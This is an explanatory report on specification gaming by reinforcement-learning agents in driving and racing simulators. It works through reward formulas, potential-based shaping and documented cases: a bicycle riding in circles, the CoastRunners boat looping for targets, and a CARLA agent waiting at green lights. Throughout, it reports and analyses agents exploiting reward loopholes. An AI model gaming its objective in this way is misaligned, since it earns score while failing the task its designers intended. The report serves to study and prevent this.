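# Specification gaming by learning agents in driving simulators

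## How driving agents are trained in simulators, and what counts as gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. It can occur wherever a program tries to maximise a score, and there are a fair number of examples from driving simulators. In these simulators, a program learns to drive a car by trying actions, receiving a score after each one, and gradually shifting towards the actions that bring higher scores. The designer wants the score to reflect good driving, but the program sometimes finds a way to earn high scores while driving badly or hardly driving at all.

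This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning, and the program that learns is the agent.

### One simulated drive

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA, the simulator used in many of the documented cases, and trained an agent in it to reach a given point in a small town. The agent gets an observation ten times per simulated second. Each observation contains the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the car's speed, the distance to the goal, any collision damage, and an instruction from a route planner, such as "turn left at the next intersection". The agent responds with an action, here three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator then advances one step and returns the next observation and a reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions (here, a neural network), and the action space is the set of actions open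 to the agent. One drive is an episode, which ends when the car reaches the goal, hits something or runs out of time.

The reward at step t is a sum of five terms:

rₜ = 1000(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 0.05(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − 0.00002(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − 2(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2(oₜ − oₜ₋₁)

Here d is the distance left to the goal in kilometres, v the speed in km/h, c the accumulated collision damage, and s and o the shares of the car's footprint that lie over the sidewalk and the opposite lane. (The paper describes d as distance travelled towards the goal, but the signs in the formula are only correct if d is the distance remaining.) A car heading for the goal at 36 km/h covers one metre per step and earns 1 point for it. Speeding up by 2 km/h during that step adds 0.1, and sliding a quarter of the car onto the sidewalk subtracts 0.5. If both happen, the reward is 0.6.

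Agents are trained to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Every term in this formula is a difference between one step and the next, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. A car that ends 400 metres closer to its goal earns 400 points for distance, whatever path it takes. A car that mounts the sidewalk loses up to 2 points and gets them back when it leaves, so a short cut across the sidewalk carries no net penalty. This follows from the formula alone, and an agent may or may not learn to exploit it.

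In training the cancellation is not quite exact, because most algorithms multiply each later reward by a discount factor, written γ, once per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ and the episode length together set the agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards can affect its choices. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward ten seconds ahead has 37 per cent of its full weight, and a reward one minute ahead about a quarter of one per cent. Discounting also encourages speed, since a metre covered now earns more than the same metre covered later. For that reason Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, gave their CARLA agent no separate reward for arriving quickly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat discounting as an aid to learning and leave it out when they work out which behaviour a reward function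 favours. The same drive can therefore have two returns, the undiscounted one that the designer would calculate and the discounted one that the algorithm is built to maximise.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used an older algorithm to train their agent for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), a survey of around 100 papers that use CARLA, reports that the most common algorithm in driving research is now Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO collects a batch of drives with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better-than-expected actions more likely. Its objective stops rewarding increases in an action's probability beyond a set fraction, typically 10 or 20 per cent, in one round. The policy therefore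 improves in small steps, which keeps training stable but means that PPO may never reach a very different policy that would score higher.

### CARLA and the other simulators

CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is an open-source simulator of urban driving built on Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine. A server computes the physics and draws the scene, while the agent runs in a separate client that sends driving commands and receives sensor readings. The simulated streets contain other cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather. The first release had two towns with 4.3 km of road in total, and more towns have been added since. CARLA remains in wide use. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a standard platform and uses six of its maps. Researchers usually grade a CARLA agent by route completion, the share of the route it drove, and by driving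 score, which multiplies that share by a penalty factor for infractions.

The cases also involve three other simulators, each of which lacks something that CARLA has. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) built Flow to study roads shared by automated and human-driven vehicles. It simulates traffic rather than one car's view of a street. A typical aim is to eliminate stop-and-go waves, so what matters is the outcome for everyone on the road. nuPlan starts from recordings of real traffic. Its 15-second scenes are two-dimensional and use real maps, and the surrounding cars either replay their recorded movements or follow a simple car-following formula. Gran Turismo is a commercial racing game in which the agent must get round a track fast and, in some versions of the task, past opponents. The track has no intersections, pedestrians or traffic lights, but the physics of grip and contact matter a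 great deal.

### Gaming and three things that resemble it

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a robot arm. The designers wanted the arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In the terms used for driving, the height was the proxy reward, which is what the agent trains on, and stacking the blocks was the true objective.

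Some surprising solutions are welcome. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on the same spectrum as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which startled experts and helped to win the game. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart, so somebody has to say what was intended. Knox and colleagues prefer "loophole" to "gaming" or "hacking", because those words seem to blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. The complaint is fair, and "gaming" in this report implies nothing about motive.

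Bad driving alone is poor evidence of gaming, because an unskilled policy also drives badly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested an agent in the town where it had trained. It reached its goal in 89 per cent of drives when the goal lay straight ahead on an empty street, in 34 per cent when the route had one turn, and in 7 per cent when the route was unrestricted and there was traffic. On that last task it strayed into the opposite lane about every 180 metres and hit a fixed object about every 420 metres. Crashing gained it no points, since a collision during training ended the episode and the agent could collect no more points for distance. The researchers attribute the poor results to too little tuning of the algorithm and to a task harder than most that reinforcement learning had handled before.

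A local optimum is harder to separate from gaming. It is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would score higher. Jaeger and colleagues encountered one when they trained a CARLA agent on an older reward that adds up separate terms for the right speed, position and orientation. They quadrupled the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps used for each update, from 256 to 1,024, and the driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the car did not drive. Standing still scored well on position and orientation but poorly on speed. By the end of training the agent had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. This suggests that it had stayed put because the first small change from standing still takes the car off the road. They hypothesise that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation and make it more likely to get stuck in local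 optima.

Knox and colleagues describe another way an agent can learn to stall. If the penalty for collisions is heavy and the agent still drives poorly, it may correctly learn that its own driving is not worth the risk, and stop moving. In both cases, standing still earns more reward than driving at the agent's current skill. Stalling differs from gaming in the strict sense because a skilled driver would earn more than a parked car. Better learning gets an agent out of a local optimum like this, but it does not remove a loophole and may uncover new ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one misses.

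Developers also choose some tactics themselves. PDM-Lite, a driving program for CARLA, follows hand-written rules. It reads the type and settings of each upcoming hazard from the benchmark software, which no existing perception system could supply, and applies special rules to some of those hazards. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, it scored 73, against 64 for their best learned agent. They consider the approach unrealistic for the variety of real roads and suggest using PDM-Lite to generate example drives for other systems to imitate. One could call this gaming the benchmark in a loose sense. But because developers wrote the rules, the score is evidence about benchmarks and the people who enter them, not about what a training process will find by itself.

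### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the simulated world

When an agent really has learned to exploit something, the fault may lie in the reward or in the simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, divides its reward-hacking cases along this line. In the first kind, the agent uses the simulation's mechanics as intended, but the reward gives points for the wrong thing. In the second, the reward may be sensible, but the agent earns it through a bug or an omission in the simulator. One example of the second kind is a game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. Rewarding seekers for finding hiders was reasonable, but the simulator's physics let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground.

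Designers also usually repair the two kinds of flaw differently, by rewriting the reward or patching the world. Yet Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the world jointly specify the task. In one of their cases, the label depends on the repair rather than the behaviour. Agents training to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them, because the game's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the area's boundary to prevent the hand-over, which makes this a flaw in the world. If they had instead subtracted points for the hand-over, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

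Jaeger and colleagues discuss a reward from earlier work that penalises collisions and leaving the road but does not reward progress. The agent in that work also learned to drive by imitating human drivers. In a simulator where other cars react, a parked car is safe, so parking for ever is optimal. In a simulator where other cars replay recorded movements, they drive straight into the parked car, so parking no longer avoids the penalty. Because the same formula makes stalling the best policy in only one of these simulators, nobody can certify a driving reward as safe from gaming by reading the formula alone.

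### A test for loopholes

Knox and colleagues drew up a set of checks to audit published driving rewards. One of them tests for learned loopholes. It compares the estimated return of a drive in which the agent did something undesirable with that of the same drive altered just enough to remove the undesirable part. If the original drive has the higher return, a loophole is likely. The check assumes that returns should rank drives as people do, so whenever people agree that drive A is worse than drive B, the return G(A) should be smaller than G(B).

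Suppose a car earns 1 point for every second it spends in the centre of its lane and 10 points on arrival, when the episode ends. The route is 300 metres long. After training, the car stays centred and drives at 3 metres per second. The altered drive changes only the speed, to 10 metres per second.

| | Observed drive, 3 m/s | Altered drive, 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 100 s | 30 s |
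| Points for lane position | 100 | 30 |
| Points for arrival | 10 | 10 |
| Return | 110 | 40 |

Crawling earns 70 points more, so the reward has a loophole. Discounting by a factor of 0.95 per second narrows the gap, but crawling still returns about 19.9 and the faster drive about 17.9. It is better to award 0.1 points per centred metre instead of 1 point per second. Both drives then return 40 before discounting, and even a small time penalty gives the faster one the higher return.

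The result is only "likely" because the test shows that the bad behaviour earned a higher return, but not whether the extra return led the agent to it. The test also doesn't identify what to repair. A car that gained speed from a physics bug would get the same result as the crawling car, and the designer would still have to choose between fixing the simulator and changing the points.

The test separates gaming from failures that resemble it reasonably well. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, a car that hits a wall 100 metres into a 400-metre route earns roughly 100 points, while the same drive without the crash earns roughly 400, so the crash suggests a lack of skill. The stalled car needs more care because the result depends on which drive it is compared with. It earns less than a competent drive along the same route, so it has not exploited a loophole by this test. It may well earn more than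 a car that accelerates and veers off the road, but that comparison is not useful because nobody would consider veering off the road an improvement on stalling.

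## Agents that drove in circles: a bicycle, a boat and a car

The crawling car above is a made-up example, but a similar failure occurred with a simulated bicycle long before CARLA existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It ended up riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

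### A bicycle that never arrived

Randløv (1998) describes the balancing half of the work in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars, and it could also shift its weight sideways, as cyclists do to enter a bend. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. The longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Agents needed about 500 falls on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training.

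The agent also had to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away, which it would almost never reach by wobbling off in a random direction. If it were rewarded only at the goal, it would have almost nothing to learn from. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used reward shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which the agent gets extra reward along the way for behaviour that should help.

A simplified example shows why the agent could earn more by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose it gets 1 point for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal and 0 points for every metre it moves away. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and then ends. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the nearest point to the goal is 40 metres closer than the farthest, so the agent earns 40 points per lap. After 25 laps it has also earned 1,000 points, and it can keep circling to earn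 more.

| | Straight ride | Circle, radius 20 m | Circle, radius 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per lap | – | 40 | 100 |
| Length of a lap | – | 126 m | 314 m |
| Laps needed for 1,000 points | – | 25 | 10 |
| Distance ridden for 1,000 points | 1,000 m | about 3,140 m | about 3,140 m |

The bottom row is the same for both circles because a lap's points and its length both grow in proportion to the radius. Any circle that doesn't enclose the goal earns 1/π points per metre, or just under a third of a point. Circling therefore overtakes the straight ride only if the agent can stay upright for more than 3 kilometres, which takes about 1,000 seconds at 11 km/h. Because the rate is the same for all these circles, the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer a 20-metre circle to a 5-metre or 200-metre one. The physics of the bicycle better explains the circles' size. *Specification Gaming Examples*,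 a copy of a much-used list of cases, describes the path as "a physically stable loop".

The same list entry describes the agent as circling the goal, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise describes small circles near the goal that bring in unlimited reward. But the reward depends on where the circle is. A bicycle on a circle centred on the goal stays at the same distance from it, so it earns nothing. If the goal is inside the circle but 5 metres off-centre, a lap earns 10 points however large the circle is. The circles that earn a high reward are those around the start, with the goal far outside.

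Discounting considerably weakens the incentive to circle, because an agent that rides straight collects its points early, while one that circles collects them slowly and for ever. If the straight ride takes T steps, circling has the higher discounted return only when γᵀ is above roughly 0.68 (1 − 1/π). At one metre per step, this requires γ above 0.9996. With γ = 0.99, the straight ride returns about 100 points and endless circling about 40.

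The 25 laps show that the reward ranks the two rides wrongly, which is enough to fail the test for loopholes that Knox and colleagues proposed. They do not show that a heavily discounting algorithm would circle if it knew how to ride straight. An agent that has only just learned to balance may not know how. A steady circle is easy to hold and earns reward from the first lap, whereas clumsy attempts to steer elsewhere may end in a fall. Some of the bicycle's circling may therefore have been a local optimum, although the reward also had a loophole.

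### How to make a loop worth nothing

The obvious repair is to subtract 1 point for every metre the agent retreats. Each lap then earns 40 points and loses 40, so 25 laps earn a total of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this repair, which is a way to add reward without changing which policy is best.

The designer first chooses a potential function, written Φ, that assigns a number to every state. A state here means everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next, such as the bicycle's position, speed and lean. One natural choice for Φ is minus the distance to the goal, which rises from −1,000 at the start to 0 on arrival. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

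F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Now add up these extra payments over a ride through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as the algorithm does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and the same happens at each later step, much as the intermediate values cancelled in the 2017 CARLA reward. This is called a telescoping sum. Without discounting, a ride that ends in the state where it began has the same potential at both ends, so the sum is zero.

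With discounting, the shaping rewards for a single lap don't add up to exactly zero, but circling forever still earns no more of them than reaching the goal. If Φ is again minus the distance to the goal, then for a bicycle that circles forever, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), or 1,000 points. A bicycle that reaches the goal also gets 1,000 points from shaping, because Φ is 0 there. The two therefore differ only in the ordinary reward for arriving.

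Similar reasoning proves that the best policy stays the best. From any state s, the shaping changes the agent's future return by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. This subtracts the same number from the value of every available action, so the action that was best before is still best.

This works only if the end term, γᵀΦ(s_T), drops out. This happens if the drive never ends and the potential stays within bounds, or if the potential is zero in every state where a drive can end. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer uses a potential that rises from 0 at the start to 1,000 at the goal, and leaves it at 700 for a car that has crashed 300 metres short. The crashed car keeps up to 700 points, so the shaping rewards crashing there more than crashing at the start.

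Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding an extra reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume something more about the task. As with the bicycle, when a loop earns a net reward, enough laps will outweigh any fixed reward for arriving. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lacked this form. In one case from their paper, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* retells, a soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Each tiny movement away from the ball and back was a loop that earned the reward again.

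The distance term in the 2017 CARLA reward nearly has the right form, but it omits the discount factor γ. Without γ, the sum leaves a remainder that acts like a small penalty for each step the car spends far from its goal. This encourages the car to reach the goal sooner and does no obvious harm here, but the theorem no longer covers the term.

The theorem is about which policy is best, and a learning algorithm may still fail to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A bad potential therefore gives the learner bad initial estimates, which training can correct, though it may take a while. *RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must respect safety rules, compared two potential-based schemes in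 a small grid world. One made learning more stable and led to an optimal result, while the other made learning slightly unstable and led to a worse result.

Shaping of this kind also preserves any flaw in the original reward. If the unshaped reward already favours going round in circles, circling remains the best policy after shaping. This limitation matters for the boat, where nobody had added any shaping.

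### A boat race without a finish

CoastRunners is a video game about racing motorboats. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on that score.

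The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that this agent raced better than people do. The post gives no point values and doesn't report how many trained agents behaved this way. It is therefore good evidence that the loophole existed and that an agent learned to exploit it, but not of how readily other agents would do the same.

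The loophole depended on how quickly the targets reappeared and how close together they were, as well as on the scoring rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a course has 60 targets worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to complete. Racing then earns 600 points, or 5 per second. If a boat circling in the lagoon can hit three targets every 5 seconds, it earns 6 points per second, or 720 in two minutes, which is 20 per cent more. If the targets take 10 seconds to reappear, circling earns only 360 points and racing is the better choice. If they never reappear, the boat can earn only 30 points in the lagoon. Spreading the three targets out would also lower the score from circling, because each lap would take longer.

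All of these versions award points in the same way, but the loophole depends on how far apart the targets are, how soon they return and whether a boat has room to turn between them. CoastRunners is therefore hard to classify as a flaw in the reward or a flaw in the simulated world. A designer could change the reward to award points for progress round the course, or change the world so that each target appears only once. Either change would remove the incentive to stay in the lagoon. A designer could also cap the total reward for one drive, so that looping eventually earns nothing more.

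The length of the race also matters. In the invented example, a boat that earns 6 points per second in the lagoon is ahead from the start of one that earns 5 on the course. A boat that earns only 3 in the lagoon can still win if the game lets it continue long after the others have finished, since after 200 seconds it matches the 600 points for completing the course. The bicycle's break-even point of 25 laps comes from the same calculation.

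Clark and Amodei suggest three broader remedies but don't test them in the post. An agent could learn by imitating people, since the vast majority of people would try to finish the race. People could also judge the agent's runs, and they speculate that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish. But they warn that an agent trained on many games in which leaving the road has only minor consequences could wrongly apply that lesson where the consequences are much more serious.

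Agents trained on human feedback can also learn to circle. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that learn from rewards given by a human trainer in tasks with a goal to reach. Trainers tended to give more positive reward than negative. When the agents discounted future reward only lightly, this produced "positive circuits", loops of states with a positive total reward. Agents gained more by repeating such a loop than by reaching the goal, which would end the rewards. The bicycle had the same problem, although here a person supplied every reward. A trainer who notices the circling and starts to punish it can break the loop, so whether someone is watching when the circling begins probably matters more than the amount of feedback.

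### A car that turned only right

Writers who collect such cases often repeat a story, credited to the programmer Mat Kelcey, about a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. The story is plausible, since a reward for speed alone is the same whether the car circles or drives straight. But Kelcey's best first-hand account of a circling vehicle, *learning to do laps with reinforcement learning and neural nets* (2016), describes a slow simulated robot that had no reward for speed and habitually turned only to the right.

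The robot had three distance sensors, pointing forward, left and right. It could step forward, turn left or turn right. A forward step earned 1 point if the way was clear and lost 1 point if the robot hit a wall, and turning earned nothing. An episode ended after 1,000 actions, or sooner if the robot went 30 actions without earning anything. Kelcey first tried a simple learning method that stored its estimates in a table, and the robot drove well. He then replaced the table with a small neural network, and the robot stopped turning left. It could still get around by making 180-degree turns to the right.

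Kelcey kept the same reward but changed the training. The robot now learned from past experiences replayed in random order, and a separate, slower-changing copy of the network supplied the targets for its estimates. The following comparison uses counts from his post.

| Per 1,000 actions | First neural network | After the change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Forward steps on a clear path | 575 | 732 |
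| Right turns | 368 | 129 |
| Left turns | 0 | 128 |
| Collisions | 57 | 11 |
| Points from forward steps, less collisions | 518 | 721 |

The robot that turned only right earned about 200 points fewer per 1,000 actions than the one that turned both ways, so it was not exploiting a loophole. Kelcey describes the habit as getting stuck in a local minimum (also called a local optimum), and better training under the same reward got rid of it.

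Kelcey points out a weakness in his reward function, which rewards any forward step, including one that takes the robot back the way it came. On a long enough straight, a robot could drive back and forth and miss out on reward only for the few actions it takes to turn round at each end. Kelcey planned to reward the robot at fixed points on the track instead of at each step. That would make progress more important, but each point should give a reward only once per lap. Otherwise the robot could keep crossing the same point to collect more reward, much as the boat did by circling in its lagoon.

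Neither Kelcey's post nor the copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* that contains the bicycle and the boat mentions the spinning car. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, says it was compiled from several existing collections and asks readers to send in more examples. Dharna and colleagues observe that such stories are seldom formally documented and mostly circulate among researchers as anecdotes or cautionary tales. They obtained new first-hand accounts of 16 of the 26 cases in their own collection. The spinning car is hearsay without a first-hand account that includes the reward and how much of it the car got by driving normally. Even if the car did spin, the cause might have been poor training, as it was for Kelcey's robot.

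*Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's build log, describes a similar but better-documented case involving a physical robot. The robot used a single camera to make ten steering decisions per second, while a separate controller held its speed constant. It first learned to drive in tight circles, and continued for as long as it had space. The builder considered this correct for the problem as stated, but not the intended behavior, and added a small penalty that kept growing until the robot drove straight. Unlike potential-based shaping, such a penalty does not cancel out along the route. It penalizes following a long bend as well as circling, so setting it too high will produce a robot that avoids corners.

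## A CARLA agent that waited at green lights

In the best-documented case from CARLA, the agent stopped at red traffic lights and learned to stay there when they turned green, whereas the bicycle, the boat and the robots all kept moving without getting anywhere.

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) designed the reward that led the agent to wait at green lights, in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. Their agent, Roach (short for "RL coach"), was meant to produce example drives for camera-based systems to imitate. The simulator gives Roach a top-down map of the road, the planned route, other road users and the traffic lights instead of camera images. Roach chooses how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake ten times per simulated second. When it reaches its destination it gets a new one, so an episode continues until the car breaks a rule or gets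 stuck.

### The Roach reward

The reward at each step is the sum of five terms. In the table, s is the car's speed in metres per second.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus one sixth of a point for each m/s between s and the desired speed |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route |
| Rotation | −1 for each radian (57 degrees) between the car's heading and the route's |
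| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changed noticeably since the previous step |
| End of episode | −1 − s for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign; −1 for straying more than 3.5 m from the route or for staying below 0.1 m/s for over 90 seconds |

Only the speed term can be positive, so all of the agent's positive reward comes from matching the desired speed. Hand-written rules set that speed to 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road and reduce it linearly towards zero as the car approaches a detected obstacle. A red light counts as an obstacle.

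Suppose a car drives along a clear road at 5 m/s, 0.4 metres off-centre and pointing 0.05 radians away from its route. It earns 0.83 for speed and loses 0.2 for position and 0.05 for rotation, for a total of 0.58 points for the step. If the same car stands at a red light at the same offset and angle, its speed of zero is exactly right and it earns 0.75.

The speed term that later made waiting attractive came from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), where it taught agents to brake. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde also trained an agent with a constant desired speed, which had to learn about red lights and pedestrians only from episodes that ended badly. It obeyed 31 per cent of traffic lights and avoided 42 per cent of pedestrians. Their best agents with a varying desired speed obeyed about 98 per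 cent of lights and avoided more than 80 per cent of pedestrians.

The agent also learns from errors in the hand-written rules. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Roach slowed down on motorways for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the rules had treated such cars as obstacles during training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's field of view, about 40 degrees wide, missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. They suggested using a better detector, or a less artificial reward that needs no detector.

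### Waiting for the next red

When the light turns green, the desired speed returns to 6 m/s. A car that stays still then earns no speed reward, but it isn't penalized either. Once the light turns red again, the car earns a full point per step for staying still. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained on this reward sometimes learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward at the next red. Lights in CARLA often have long red phases and short green ones, so the agent goes only briefly without reward.

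Jaeger and colleagues show an agent stopped at a green light after roughly 2 million samples, or about 56 hours of driving at ten steps per second. In many training runs, the agent later no longer waited at green lights, but the finished policies still approached them more slowly than usual. In one example, the car slows from 4 to 3 m/s near the light and speeds up to 5 m/s once it is past. The researchers presume that the car is trying to catch the next red light.

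This evidence is first-hand, from people who had access to the reward, the code and the trained agents. No one has comparable evidence for the spinning car. However, they don't report how many runs the agent waited in, or for how long, and they illustrate the later slowing with three moments from a single run.

### When waiting earns more than driving

An example with invented timings shows how bad a driver has to be before waiting is the better choice. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10. This proportion is realistic, since Toromanoff and colleagues report that CARLA's lights are green 25 per cent of the time. A waiting car earns 1 point per step on red and 0 on green. A driving car earns 1 point per step but has a probability p of crashing at each step, which ends the episode.

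If we ignore where the light is in its cycle, waiting earns an average of 0.75 points per step. With a discount factor γ, the return from waiting forever is

W = 0.75 / (1 − γ)

The driving car collects a reward t steps ahead only if it has not crashed by then, which has a probability of (1 − p)ᵗ. Its expected return is

D = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Driving wins when D is greater than W, which simplifies to

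p < (1 − γ) / (3γ)

Roach's discount factor was 0.99. The threshold is then about 0.0034, or one crash per 300 steps, which is 30 seconds of driving.

| Average driving before a crash | Return from driving | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 | 75 |
| 30 seconds | 75 | 75 |
| 100 seconds | 91 | 75 |
| No crashes | 100 | 75 |

Including Roach's 7-point penalty for a crash at full speed changes the threshold only slightly, to about one crash per 325 steps. Most of the loss comes from the episode ending, which deprives the agent of up to 100 points of future reward.

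Early in training, an agent that drives on may well crash or leave its lane within seconds, so waiting at the light is the better choice until its driving improves enough. This fits what Jaeger and colleagues saw, since the habit appeared early and later disappeared in many runs. It also suggests why the habit can take a while to disappear, because an agent that stays parked gets little practice at driving.

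The values behind this average differ greatly between the start and the end of the green. When the light has just turned green, the next red is 100 steps away, and discounting cuts its value by almost two-thirds. Waiting is then worth only about 35 points, and it beats driving only if the car crashes more often than once per 54 steps. With one second of green left, waiting is worth about 88 points, and driving is better only if the car crashes less than once per 700 steps. Under these timings, only a very poor driver would wait through a whole green, but a fairly good one might prefer to stop for a light that is about to change.

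Roach's reward did include a rule against parking, which ends the episode after 90 seconds. But 90 seconds is 900 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward that far ahead has about one ten-thousandth of its full weight, so even a loss of 100 points then counts for about 0.01 points when the wait begins. Zhang and colleagues applied this rule regardless of why the car had stopped. Toromanoff and colleagues had used a more specific rule, which ended the episode when a car was stuck "for no reason", meaning that it was neither behind an obstacle nor at a red light. A car parked at a green light with a clear road ahead fits that description.

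### Loophole or local optimum?

Jaeger and colleagues call the waiting an "infinite reward loophole", but they also describe training runs as escaping a local minimum. The distinction matters because better training would fix the waiting only if it is a local minimum.

The test that Knox and colleagues proposed compares a bad drive with the same drive without the bad part. Without discounting, the waiting car earns 300 points over one 40-second cycle in the illustration, while a car that leaves on green and drives well earns 400. The reward ranks these two correctly, so waiting through the green is stalling as defined earlier, a choice that makes sense only for an agent that drives poorly. The runs in which the agent stopped waiting under an unchanged reward also support this interpretation.

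The reward has a flaw that better driving would not remove. A step at a red light earns as much as a step of perfect driving, so a car that spends half its time at red lights can match the return of one that meets none, although it covers far less ground. An imperfect driver earns more at a red light than on the road, as the crooked car did when it earned 0.75 at the light and 0.58 on the road. To maximize its return, any agent that can cause more red lights without losing reward elsewhere should do so.

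Slowing down to catch a red light usually loses the agent points, however. If a car drives at 3 m/s instead of 4 over the last 12 metres before a green light, it arrives one second later. It earns the same 20 points over those 12 metres at either speed, but it loses one second of further driving, which would earn about 8 points at 5 m/s. If the green lasts 10 seconds and the agent cannot tell when it will end, the extra second raises its chance of meeting the red by one in ten. A driver that never crashes earns about 16 points more by catching the red than by driving on, so the expected gain from the delay is only 1.6 points. Slowing down would gain points only if the green were much shorter or the agent crashed a lot.

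The finished policies may therefore slow down for some reason other than trying to catch red lights. The slowing could be left over from the earlier habit, or it could be caution at junctions, where other cars cross the agent's path. A comparison with junctions that have no traffic lights would help settle the question, but Jaeger and colleagues do not report one. The waiting at green lights is well established and is best described as stalling, but the evidence that a skilled agent kept exploiting the lights is much weaker.

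### What happened with larger mini-batches

This reward was also behind the failure mentioned earlier, in which a larger mini-batch left the car parked on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues first replaced Roach's PPO settings with a standard set from research on Atari games, which raised the driving score from 22 to 33 and cut the training time from 32 hours to 22. Using the average of the policy's action distribution instead of its most likely value raised the score to 34. They then compared the two mini-batch sizes under the Roach reward and their own simpler reward, CaRL. The table gives the average driving score, out of 100, and the standard deviation across training runs.

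| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The terms of the Roach reward show why an agent early in training might stay parked. On a clear road, a car parked straight in the centre of its lane scores zero on every term. A car driving at full speed but 2 metres off-centre earns 1 point for speed and loses 1 for position, so it also scores zero, and it risks a crash. The agent has to learn to accelerate and steer at about the same time before driving is worth more than parking.

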